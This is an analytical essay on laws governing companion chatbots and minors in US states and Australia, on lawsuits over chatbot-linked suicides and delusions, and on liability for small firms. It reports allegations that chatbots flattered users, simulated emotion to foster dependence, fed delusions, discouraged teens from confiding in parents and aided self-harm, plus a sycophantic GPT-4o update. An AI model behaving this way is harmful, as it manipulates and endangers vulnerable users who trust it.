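A rule that applies only when a firm knows a user is a child costs firms little and doesn't intrude on users' privacy, but it gives firms a reason not to ask about age. Many states therefore extend the rule to firms that have "reason to know", so that a firm cannot ignore a user who keeps mentioning her ninth-grade homework. A compulsory age check protects far more children but somewhat reduces the privacy of 900,000 adults. Applying the protections to everyone by default requires no check and is the only option that protects most of the vulnerable adults, but it restricts nine adults for every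 child.

Phones could make age checks less intrusive. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and to send apps a signal with the user's age bracket (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. An app developer that receives the signal can no longer deny knowing the user's age range.

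A similar Colorado law extends that knowledge to every platform on which the user reaches the app, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices*. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must rely on that information instead. The signal depends on the age somebody entered, so a child who inherits a parent's old tablet may appear to be an adult.

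### California's move from SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires a suicide and self-harm protocol for users of any age, but its other protections for children applied only if the operator knew that a user was a minor. The operator then had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, remind the child every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

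Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, drops that trigger. An operator must determine every user's age or give everyone the child protections. Apps can use the phone's age signal. On the web, where there may be no signal, operators must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed regulations under that law allow facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own declaration. California would therefore accept an age that somebody typed into a phone but not one typed into a website.

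Most of the other duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply only to operators that admit children. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, these operators must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as the risk of privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination. They must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks they find. Some general-purpose chatbots are likely to meet the state's definition of a companion. For those chatbots, an update like the one that made GPT-4o more sycophantic would probably require a new assessment.

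The enacted text on GovBuddy also sets defaults that only a parent can change:

- the chatbot does not carry over memories from earlier conversations, with some flexibility for users aged 16 and 17
- it sends no push notifications
- a continuous session lasts no more than an hour
- total use is no more than two hours a day

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay on. The operator must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

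If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Notifying a parent could bring help quickly to a teenager who has told nobody else, but teenagers who know that the app may alert their parents might stop confiding in it. The law prohibits notification where it would risk serious harm to the child, though the operator may know nothing about the child's home life.

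Operators must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. Those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, so one negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost an operator up to $500 million.

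The timetable appears to leave a gap, because the law repeals SB 243's rules on break reminders and sexual content from 1 January 2027 but their replacements do not start until July. The suicide and self-harm protocol remains in force throughout.

An operator can avoid having to learn users' ages by giving everyone the child protections, but it then cannot change the default settings for a user until it has "actual knowledge" that the user is an adult. A 40-year-old would therefore be limited to two hours a day unless the operator learned her age. This option may suit an app that people use for twenty minutes a day, but few companion app operators would choose it.

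An operator can avoid most of the law by excluding children. It must then check ages and publish how it does so, but it needs no child risk assessment, protective defaults or audit. With the age check in the example, 10,000 minors would still get in and use the adult version. A firm that expects few children might reasonably prefer this option, but the law also encourages operators to exclude children from apps that do them some good.

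### New York's twelve barred features

New York's S9051B concentrates on what a chatbot may do. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars features that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
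- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- present the chatbot's personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions without being asked
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
- deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies
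- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- put engagement ahead of safety
- produce sexually explicit material

The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation. A customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot discuss other topics. The clothing shop's returns assistant would lose the exemption if it could also chat about a customer's weekend, and the shop would then have to remove the barred features or check users' ages.

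As written, these bans are stricter than California's. California requires "reasonable measures" against excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context, while New York bars "flattery or sycophancy" without mentioning reasonableness. If 100,000 teenagers each received 20 replies a day and 1 reply in 10,000 was flattering, there would be 200 flattering replies a day. If each counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation would add up to $5 million a day. A court might decide that an occasional slip is not a "design feature", but the firm cannot be sure of that in advance.

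Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear. A chatbot is presumably giving feedback when it calls a good essay good and flattering its user when it calls every essay brilliant, but most cases fall somewhere between. The attorney general can issue regulations, and sample conversations marked acceptable or unacceptable would help firms more than another definition.

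Two of the bans could make it harder to help a child in distress. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts, the memory rule appears to stop the chatbot from using that information the next day. The rule on unprompted emotional questions might stop it from asking whether the child is all right. New York's earlier law on AI companions, which remains in force, requires a crisis protocol, so firms may have to reconcile the two laws. California avoids the memory problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of persistent memory.

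New York's age rule has also caused confusion. The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but it lets an operator provide the barred features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a covered minor. A firm that never checks must therefore withhold the features from everyone, even though it doesn't know that any user is a minor. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group about an earlier version, called the check and the actual-knowledge standard contradictory. The two are compatible if the definition protects a firm that checks properly and makes an honest mistake, though the drafting could have made that clearer.

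Until detailed age-assurance regulations apply, the operator can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that does not need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information collected immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to be kept. These rules reduce the loss of privacy, although adults still have to trust the operator or its contractor to follow them.

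### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's HB 26-1263 requires operators of conversational AI services to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it may not use points or rewards to keep them engaged, and it must take measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. For users of all ages, operators must disclose that the service is AI and have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the governor signed the bill on 29 May 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

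The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, gives details of the age duty. An operator could not rely only on users' own declarations, make government identification the only option, or treat an inconclusive check as proof that a user is an adult. To judge whether a method is commercially reasonable, the department would consider the operator's size and resources and the cost and effectiveness of the alternatives.

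Under the draft, operators should also reassess a user's age from later evidence, such as repeated talk of high school. This would catch some children the first check missed, but operators would have to analyse adults' conversations too, and the draft limits them to collecting only the data they need for age assurance. A small model that outputs only an age estimate and stores no text might satisfy both requirements, and would be much easier to justify than keeping a file of revealing remarks.

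Parents who wanted a stronger law objected to the phrases "technically feasible measures" and "reasonable measures" (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). Their concern is understandable, because a firm could claim that it had done all its technology allowed. The August draft makes that claim harder to defend, because the department would consider whether other firms already have comparable safeguards, whether the operator tested its own safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether it could have substantially altered the service or chosen not to deploy it.

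Business groups have objected to the scope and the timetable. NetChoice, a technology trade association, wants the rules to exclude general-purpose productivity tools because the law is mainly about companion-style services. But many young people seek mental health advice from general-purpose chatbots, and an exemption based on how a firm markets its product would leave them without the law's protections. An exemption for tools that cannot hold such conversations would be safer.

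The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026) acknowledged several improvements but asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The department had kept the January date and promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". That promise helps a firm making a serious effort, but it does not bind a later attorney general.

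| | California | New York | Colorado, with August draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Almost any that hold a continuing conversation | Public services that mainly simulate human conversation |
| Age | Determine it or protect everyone | Withhold barred features until a check is complete | Estimate it and reassess |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Barred | No separate rule, but measures against simulated emotional dependence |
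| Memory | Off until a parent changes it, except for safety | No health or personal matters from earlier sessions | Off by default, with exceptions for safety |
| Daily time limit for minors | Two hours unless a parent changes it | None | None |
| Main duties start | July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

### Other states and Australia

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws that twelve states had passed before Adam's Law and S9051B. All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors, which usually apply when the provider knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor.

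Connecticut goes further by forbidding a firm to offer a companion chatbot to minors if the firm could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is *capable* of certain harmful interactions. Since a language model can produce almost anything with some probability, a strict reading of the law could exclude minors from nearly every companion app. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because he feared it would have this effect.

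Georgia, like Colorado, requires providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, but only where that is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. A homework assistant with reliable filters might not need to check anyone's age, which would protect its users' privacy and spare the firm the expense. But Georgia's test covers only this one hazard. A companion app that never produces sexual content could still make a child dependent on it or respond badly when she mentions suicide.

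Australia's approach is similar but covers more hazards. Industry bodies draft online safety codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, decides whether to register them. Codes that took effect in March 2026 cover companion chatbots capable of producing sexual, violent or self-harm material. A service's duties depend on the risk that children will be exposed to this material, and higher-risk services must use age assurance. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. Australia's approach seems a better use of proportionality than Georgia's, but the codes mainly address harmful material and might not cover a chatbot that is merely too agreeable.

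### Free speech

American laws must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, because states may keep pornography from children and the law burdened adults only incidentally.

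These rulings suggest that age checks for sexual content are fairly safe from legal challenge, which favours Georgia's narrow design. New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions look more vulnerable because they depend on what the chatbot tells the user, and the speech they ban is not obscene. California's limits on notifications and session length are easier to present as rules about product design, but they also restrict access to lawful conversation. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

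Vague wording can also affect adults whose conversations the state did not intend to regulate, because a firm that cannot tell flattery from encouragement may make its chatbot cold towards everyone. A narrower rule, such as one against praising a plan to stop eating, would be easier to follow and to defend in court.

### Adults in crisis

An age rule gives a contented seventeen-year-old extra protection that a suicidal thirty-year-old doesn't get. Crisis protocols partly correct this error because they depend on what users write rather than their age. They also suit vulnerability that comes and goes.

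The simplest protocols provide a hotline number, which may not be enough for someone who has already ignored it. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require firms to escalate their response when signs of crisis are repeated or severe. Tobey and colleagues note that Oregon also requires firms to follow clinical best practice when deciding how the chatbot should respond to someone who remains suicidal after receiving crisis information. Several states' protocols also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

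A crisis protocol takes effect only after a user shows signs of crisis. It does little for a man who talks to a companion app for nine hours a day and never mentions harming himself. Legislators could require firms to apply California's limits on session length and notifications to adults by default, while letting them turn the limits off. That would protect some vulnerable adults without restricting anyone who objects, but the users who most need the limits may be the most likely to turn them off.

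## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and the care owed to vulnerable people

Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death can sue even if their state has no chatbot law. They mostly rely on tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Three mid-20th-century British cases set out how much care is owed to unusually vulnerable people, and American judges use similar reasoning when they ask whether a firm took reasonable care.

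### A garage, a pavement and a cricket ground

In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the council should have given goggles to Mr Paris, a garage hand it knew had only one good eye. He was hammering at a bolt under a vehicle when a splinter of metal blinded that eye. The court's reason was that the same accident would do him far more harm than it would do other workers, even though he was no more likely to be hit and employers did not usually provide goggles for this work.

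In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen had laid a long-handled hammer across a pavement to keep people away from a trench. The hammer was enough to warn sighted people, but John Haley, who was blind, missed it with his white stick, fell and lost his hearing. About one Londoner in 500 was blind, and the House of Lords held that the board should have expected blind pedestrians, although it knew nothing about Haley himself. A light fence two feet high would have protected him.

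*Bolton v Stone* (1951) shows when a risk is small enough to leave unaddressed. A batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road nearly 100 yards away. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), the judges added that a firm needs a good reason, such as considerable expense, to ignore even a small risk of serious harm.

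In Hand's formula, the victim's vulnerability raised the severity of the harm (L) in *Paris* and its probability (P) in *Haley*, while the probability was tiny in *Bolton*. A chatbot firm cannot rely on *Bolton* just because the risk to each user is tiny, since the Lords considered every ball hit out of the ground, and the firm's risk must likewise be counted across all its users. If 1 user in 100,000 comes to serious harm each year, an app with 1,000 users can expect one case a century, but an app with two million can expect 20 a year. Even the small app should probably show a crisis line, because it costs almost nothing.

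### The thin-skull rule

Under the thin-skull rule, a defendant who carelessly injures someone must pay for all the resulting harm, even if a healthier person would have been hurt less. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered cancer in tissue that was already premalignant, and he died three years later. His employer had to pay for the death, although it could have foreseen only a burn.

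The rule determines how much a careless defendant pays. The claimant must still prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, because someone who would have suffered the same harm anyway has no loss to recover. Mr Paris's bad eye, by contrast, helped to show carelessness, because it was the reason the council owed him goggles.

Rare, severe losses affect how much protection is worth buying. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice costs 99 of every 100 victims £1,000 each and the other one £500,000. The average loss is £5,990, so a firm that budgets for the typical £1,000 loss underestimates its liability about sixfold.

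### When a suicidal or delusional user is foreseeable

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. That is about 1 in 670, not far from the share of Londoners who were blind. After publishing that figure, the company could hardly argue that suicidal users were unforeseeable.

The figure alone is not enough to win a case, however. It was published too late to prove what OpenAI knew about users who died before October 2025, although their families can ask for the company's internal records. A family must also identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, like the light fence. And American courts sometimes find no duty even where harm is foreseeable. In *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had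 no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The families suing OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT made matters worse, while the pastors had only failed to help.

Some users tell the chatbot about their condition, which makes their cases more like *Paris*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports a claim by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The father alleges that his son told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts nearly four weeks before his death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

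"No employee knew, because only software had processed the messages" seems a weak defence for a company that built a system to detect such messages. Ocean Bank lost to Patco even though no one at the bank had looked at the risk score its software produced.

Harm to people who never used the chatbot is harder to foresee. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Such harm is easier to foresee after a specific warning. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that she was in danger (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain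 Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order was a temporary precaution and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with role-playing characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he became dependent on the chatbot and that it had sexual conversations with him. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

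The company asked the court to dismiss the case. According to filings quoted by George Mason University (2026), it compared the suit to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. It also argued that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, the negligence claim survived because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the danger when they released the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that Google had to stay in the case because Garcia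 alleged that it contributed technology and essential infrastructure, which could make it liable as a component manufacturer.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that the app was defective or caused the death. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

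### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They also say the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

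If that is true, the family can point to a precaution that was already available, like the fence in *Haley*. OpenAI could argue that cutting off a distressed teenager may leave him with nobody to talk to, so a court would have to decide whether cutting him off would have been safer than giving a better reply.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of risk for years, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards. No court has decided which account is right.

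A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, at the end of January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Coordination lets the families share evidence and puts their common legal questions before one judge, but it does not guarantee that every court will answer those questions the same way. A separate federal case, about a man who killed his mother and himself, raises many of the same claims, and Courthouse News reports that the judge has refused to halt it.

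### The eight state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not.

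The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users harm themselves or others. They also say OpenAI used flattery and imitated human feeling to make people dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it meets certain conditions, a demand that has little to do with vulnerable users. The suits are at an early stage, and these claims are still allegations.

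OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many rival products lack. The company requires users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

Average daily use is weak evidence about the teenagers most at risk. If 1 percent of teenage users spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. A court that followed *Paris* and *Haley* would ask what OpenAI did for that 1 percent.

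The states have an advantage over the families because they rely mainly on consumer protection law. A state that proves a company misled the public can usually obtain penalties without proving that the product caused any particular death. However, such a claim is of little use against a firm that never promised safety. This may be one reason the states also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health.

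### Emotional injury and the cause of a suicide

Negligence law recognises death as an injury, but it may not recognise months of delusion or dependence. The law professor Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that emotional distress is often not enough to support a claim unless it is tied to a physical injury, though courts have relaxed this limit somewhat. The usual justification is that a wider rule would let almost anyone sue over almost any upset.

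Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a middle course in which courts allow claims for emotional or economic injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If a companion app spent months persuading a man that his family was plotting against him, its developer could be liable if a person who did the same could be. A user who merely felt hurt by a blunt reply would have no claim. This boundary seems sensible, but flattery would be hard to classify because people who flatter their friends rarely commit a serious wrong.

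Causation is hard to prove even when the injury is a death. Adam Raine's parents must show that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken proper care. The conversation logs help, since most suicide investigations have no such record, but they don't show what he would have done after a different reply. Under the thin-skull rule, his earlier troubles would not excuse OpenAI if it made his condition worse, but it would still owe nothing for the death if he would have died anyway.

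American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieves the defendant of responsibility, with exceptions such as when the defendant's conduct caused the mental illness that led to it. In England, the House of Lords was more generous to claimants in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). It held an employer liable for the death of a man who developed severe depression after an accident at work and killed himself nearly six years later.

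The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a statement on how English law would handle harm from AI. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement suggests that experts could run simulations with different safeguards, and that judges could draw inferences against a firm that failed to keep relevant records. Deleting logs may therefore leave a firm worse off than keeping embarrassing ones.

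The UKJT also mentions *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), which concerned workers exposed to asbestos by several employers. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, so the Lords held that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), they ruled that each employer had to pay only its share, though Parliament soon reversed that for this type of cancer.

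The same approach would suit the companion app that raises yearly hospital cases from 20 to 25. All 25 claims could fail under the ordinary test, because the chance that the app caused any one case is only 20 percent. If each claimant instead received 20 percent of full compensation, the firm would pay the equivalent of five full awards, matching the five extra cases. However, English courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow and may well refuse to extend it to chatbots.

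### Products, services and speech

Families call a chatbot a product because strict product liability does not require them to prove carelessness. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs in Raine's case argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, and courts have split on similar questions. In 2023, a California judge hearing claims against social media companies held that their platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue, so the families suing OpenAI could still win if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

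Whether a claim is labelled product liability or negligence may matter less than the lawyers' efforts suggest. Bryan Choi points out that most of modern product liability law depends on what was reasonable, much as negligence does. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it is more flexible and takes more account of a risky technology's benefits to others. Because carelessness is hard to prove, he would add a "malfunction doctrine". Under it, a jury could hear a case without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect.

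The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In Britain, strict liability generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing how the law treats software.

Judge Conway said in *Garcia* that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She left room to reconsider, though Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, presents this as a ruling that the outputs are not protected. Firms may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Bryan Choi reports substantial doubts about whether it applies to text an AI system generates itself. Families have the best chance of avoiding both the free speech and Section 230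 defences when they complain about a chatbot's design, such as missing age checks, rather than the opinions in its output.

### A firm that uses another company's model

Character Technologies and OpenAI built their own systems, so none of these cases decides what a firm owes when it uses another company's model. But under *Paris* and *Haley*, the care required depends on who might get hurt and what the firm knows about them, and the deployer often knows more about those people than the company that trained the model does.

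| Question | Company that trained the model | Firm that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| Which vulnerable users are foreseeable? | A small share of a very large public | Those its own service attracts, such as a clinic's patients |
| Is there a duty of care in England? | Unlikely for unforeseeable uses of a general model | More likely |
| Could US product liability apply? | Yes, perhaps as the maker of a component, as alleged in *Garcia* | Yes, if it sells the chatbot as its own product |
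| Who is responsible for false statements to customers? | Probably not this company | Probably this firm, if the chatbot appears to speak for it |

A Canadian tribunal applied the last point in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$650 in damages.

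The UKJT considers that professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate an AI system before using it or fail to oversee its output. A hospital may be liable even if it did everything reasonable, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer of the faulty tool. The UKJT's statement is not binding, but the clinic with the triage chatbot would be unwise to assume that its vendor will be liable for the chatbot's mistakes.

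A&O Shearman calls firms in this position the "squeezed middle". Suppose the companion app's owner has to pay a family £1 million, and its contract caps the model provider's liability at £50,000. Unless the owner has insurance, it must pay the other £950,000 itself, even if the fault was mostly in the model. A large customer might negotiate a higher cap, but a firm with five employees probably has to accept the standard terms.

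Liability can also discourage firms from finding and fixing risks. The UKJT suggests that an application developer who issues updates to fix risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman thinks the danger of leaving a known fault in place will usually outweigh that concern. Ramakrishnan is more concerned about research, because a company that measures how many of its users are suicidal creates evidence for future plaintiffs, while one that never measures can plead ignorance. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate their risks. The same argument supports requiring the owner of a companion app to count its users in crisis.

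## How duties vary with the size of the firm

Small firms ask for lighter duties because safeguards cost them more per person protected. The people these firms harm have an interest in stricter duties, since a small firm may be unable to compensate them. Legislators have responded with full or partial exemptions, flexible standards and lower fines. They usually define "small" by staff or revenue, and occasionally by the number of people a firm affects.

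### Why fixed costs favour lighter duties

An employer that buys a CV scorer has to study the law, write a procedure, train its recruiters and read the vendor's documents, whether it screens 20 applicants or a million. Suppose this work costs €30,000 a year, that checking a sample of rejected CVs costs another €2 per application, and that the two together prevent €5 of expected harm per application:

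| Deployer | Applications a year | Cost per application | Total cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village shop | 20 | €1,502 | €30,040 | €100 |
| Mid-sized employer | 5,000 | €8 | €40,000 | €25,000 |
| Recruitment platform | 1,000,000 | €2.03 | €2,030,000 | €5,000,000 |

The package is worth its cost only above 10,000 applications a year. William Brock and David Evans argued more generally in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985) that lighter rules for small firms can leave society better off when compliance has economies of scale.

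But if the sample checks alone prevent €3 of the €5 of harm per application, the example supports exempting the shop only from the €30,000 of fixed work. The checks would be worth their cost of €2 per application at any firm size, and the shop would pay €40 to prevent €60 of harm. The cut-off also depends on the number of applicants. A manufacturer with 2,000 employees and 400 applicants a year has nearly as good a case for relief as the shop, while a platform with five employees and many applicants has none.

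Small deployers also pay for their vendors' compliance. ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, cites European Commission estimates that compliance for one high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. A vendor that spends €300,000 has to recover €30,000 from each customer if it has ten, but only €300 if it has a thousand. Strict duties on providers may therefore favour large vendors even if every small deployer is exempt.

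### What privacy law did to small firms

The EU's GDPR offers some evidence because it has applied to firms of almost every size since 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that firms exposed to the regulation lost about 8 percent of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much, while the largest ones had no significant loss.

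*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The paper estimated a large loss to consumers but did not put a value on the privacy they gained. A similar omission would be serious for companion apps, since users may be better off if an app that cannot afford a crisis protocol closes.

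Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated because websites mostly dropped the smaller ones. The number in use had recovered by the end of 2018. The small suppliers lost business because their customers dropped them, and an exemption might not have prevented that. Likewise, a bank may refuse to buy credit-scoring software from an exempt vendor because the vendor has no documents to show it.

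### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The economist Steven Shavell explained the main danger of small firms in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to consider harm beyond that amount. Shavell showed that firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care, engage in too much risky activity and buy too little insurance.

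Suppose a companion app has a 10 percent chance each year of causing £10 million of harm, and a £120,000 safeguard would cut the chance to 4 percent. The safeguard prevents £600,000 of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy it. The firm's decision will depend on its assets and on the type of liability. A firm under strict liability pays for the harm however careful it was, while a firm under negligence pays only if it went without the safeguard.

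| Firm's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does the firm buy the safeguard for £120,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £600,000 | £1,000,000 | Yes, under either rule |
| £1.5 million | £90,000 | £150,000 | Only under negligence |
| £500,000 | £30,000 | £50,000 | No |

Negligence works better for the middle firm because adopting the safeguard removes all of its liability. Neither rule works for the poorest firm, and raising the damages would not help because the firm could not pay them.

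This is a strong argument for requiring safeguards in advance from firms with few assets, which is nearly the reverse of a small-firm exemption. Compulsory insurance is an alternative. An insurer that covered the full £10 million would expect to pay out £1 million a year without the safeguard and £400,000 with it. If the insurer could check for the safeguard and set the premium accordingly, spending £120,000 on the safeguard would cut the firm's premium by about £600,000. But the firm with £500,000 of assets might be unable to afford even the lower premium, and would then have to close or admit fewer users.

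The problem is less serious where the worst possible harm is small, as with the returns assistant, or where victims can also sue a richer company, as Megan Garcia did when she sued Google.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

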